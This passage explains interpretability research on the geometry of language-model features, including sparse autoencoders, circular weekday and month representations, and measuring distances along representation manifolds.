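Researchers search for these directions with sparse autoencoders. Like the sparse coding used on word vectors, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few of many learned directions, which researchers call features. It computes the coefficients for a hidden state x in one step, as ReLU(Ex), where E is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

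Superposition alone doesn't explain why one feature would be close to another. Mendel (2024) points out in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work. But *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features that tend to be active together also cluster together in space, far more than they would by chance. Features for mathematics and code, for example, formed a distinct region.

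A high cosine between two features can mean several things. The features may stand for categories with the same parent, such as *mammal* and *bird*, they may be active in the same texts, or they may be parts of a single concept that needs more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) explains how the last case arises. Two features are enough to describe a plane, but most points on it would then need both to be active. Training penalises each additional active feature, so the autoencoder tends to learn many features that point in different directions around the plane, and neighbouring ones have high cosines.

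The causal inner product can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it is based on output vectors and applies only to the last layer, while sparse autoencoders are often applied to earlier ones. Park and colleagues call the interpretation of those layers' geometry an open question. When comparing two features, it therefore helps to check their cosine against those of random pairs from the same autoencoder and to look at the texts that activate each feature.

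### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues grouped features with high cosines and found planes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B where the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the cosines measured from the centre are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. The directions for *Monday* and *Thursday* are then almost opposite, but only because the days are three apart in the week.

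Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average, the answers shifted towards those for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

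### Measuring distance along a curve

The cosine between two distant points on a curve can be a poor guide to how far apart they are along it. Suppose a model represents the time of year by an angle t and the vector

(cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √2

| Months apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.43 | −1 |

January has a higher cosine with May than with March. But for dates less than about two months apart, the cosine falls steadily as the gap grows, and these short-range cosines are enough to recover the distances between dates further apart.

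Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove this more generally. They assume that nearby values at distance d have vectors of length one with cosine g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two such vectors is then

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

since g(0) = 1. A short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up many short steps gives distances along the whole curve in the same proportion, even if the cosines between distant points are misleading.

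Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between points through the links. For dates of the year in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the lengths of these routes had a correlation of 0.97 with the true gaps between dates. The cosines didn't match the true gaps for dates far apart. The evidence for colours was weaker.

In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order along a curve, but they weren't evenly spaced. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, so the fit needs confirmation on other models.

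The method also has practical limits. The text embeddings fitted the theory only after the researchers reduced them to their first few principal components, although the discarded components often had clear structure. A single false link between distant parts of a curve can make the measured distance along it far too short.

### Are there points between the days?

A curve through the seven days of the week doesn't guarantee that the points between them mean anything. But Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved *Monday* towards *Sunday* on the circle, and "very late" moved it towards *Tuesday*, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

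Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved an early layer's hidden state around the circle of weekdays in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they did this in a layer near the output, the change was smoother.

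They then gave the model sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different clock times. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between times lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, the time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a day halfway towards the next barely affected the hour the model predicted, but an equally large move along the separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

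Gupta and colleagues also examined almost 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text that ended in a weekday. The hidden states formed seven clusters with empty space between them. One can therefore recover the order of the days by following the circle, but a point halfway between *Monday* and *Tuesday* doesn't represent midnight.
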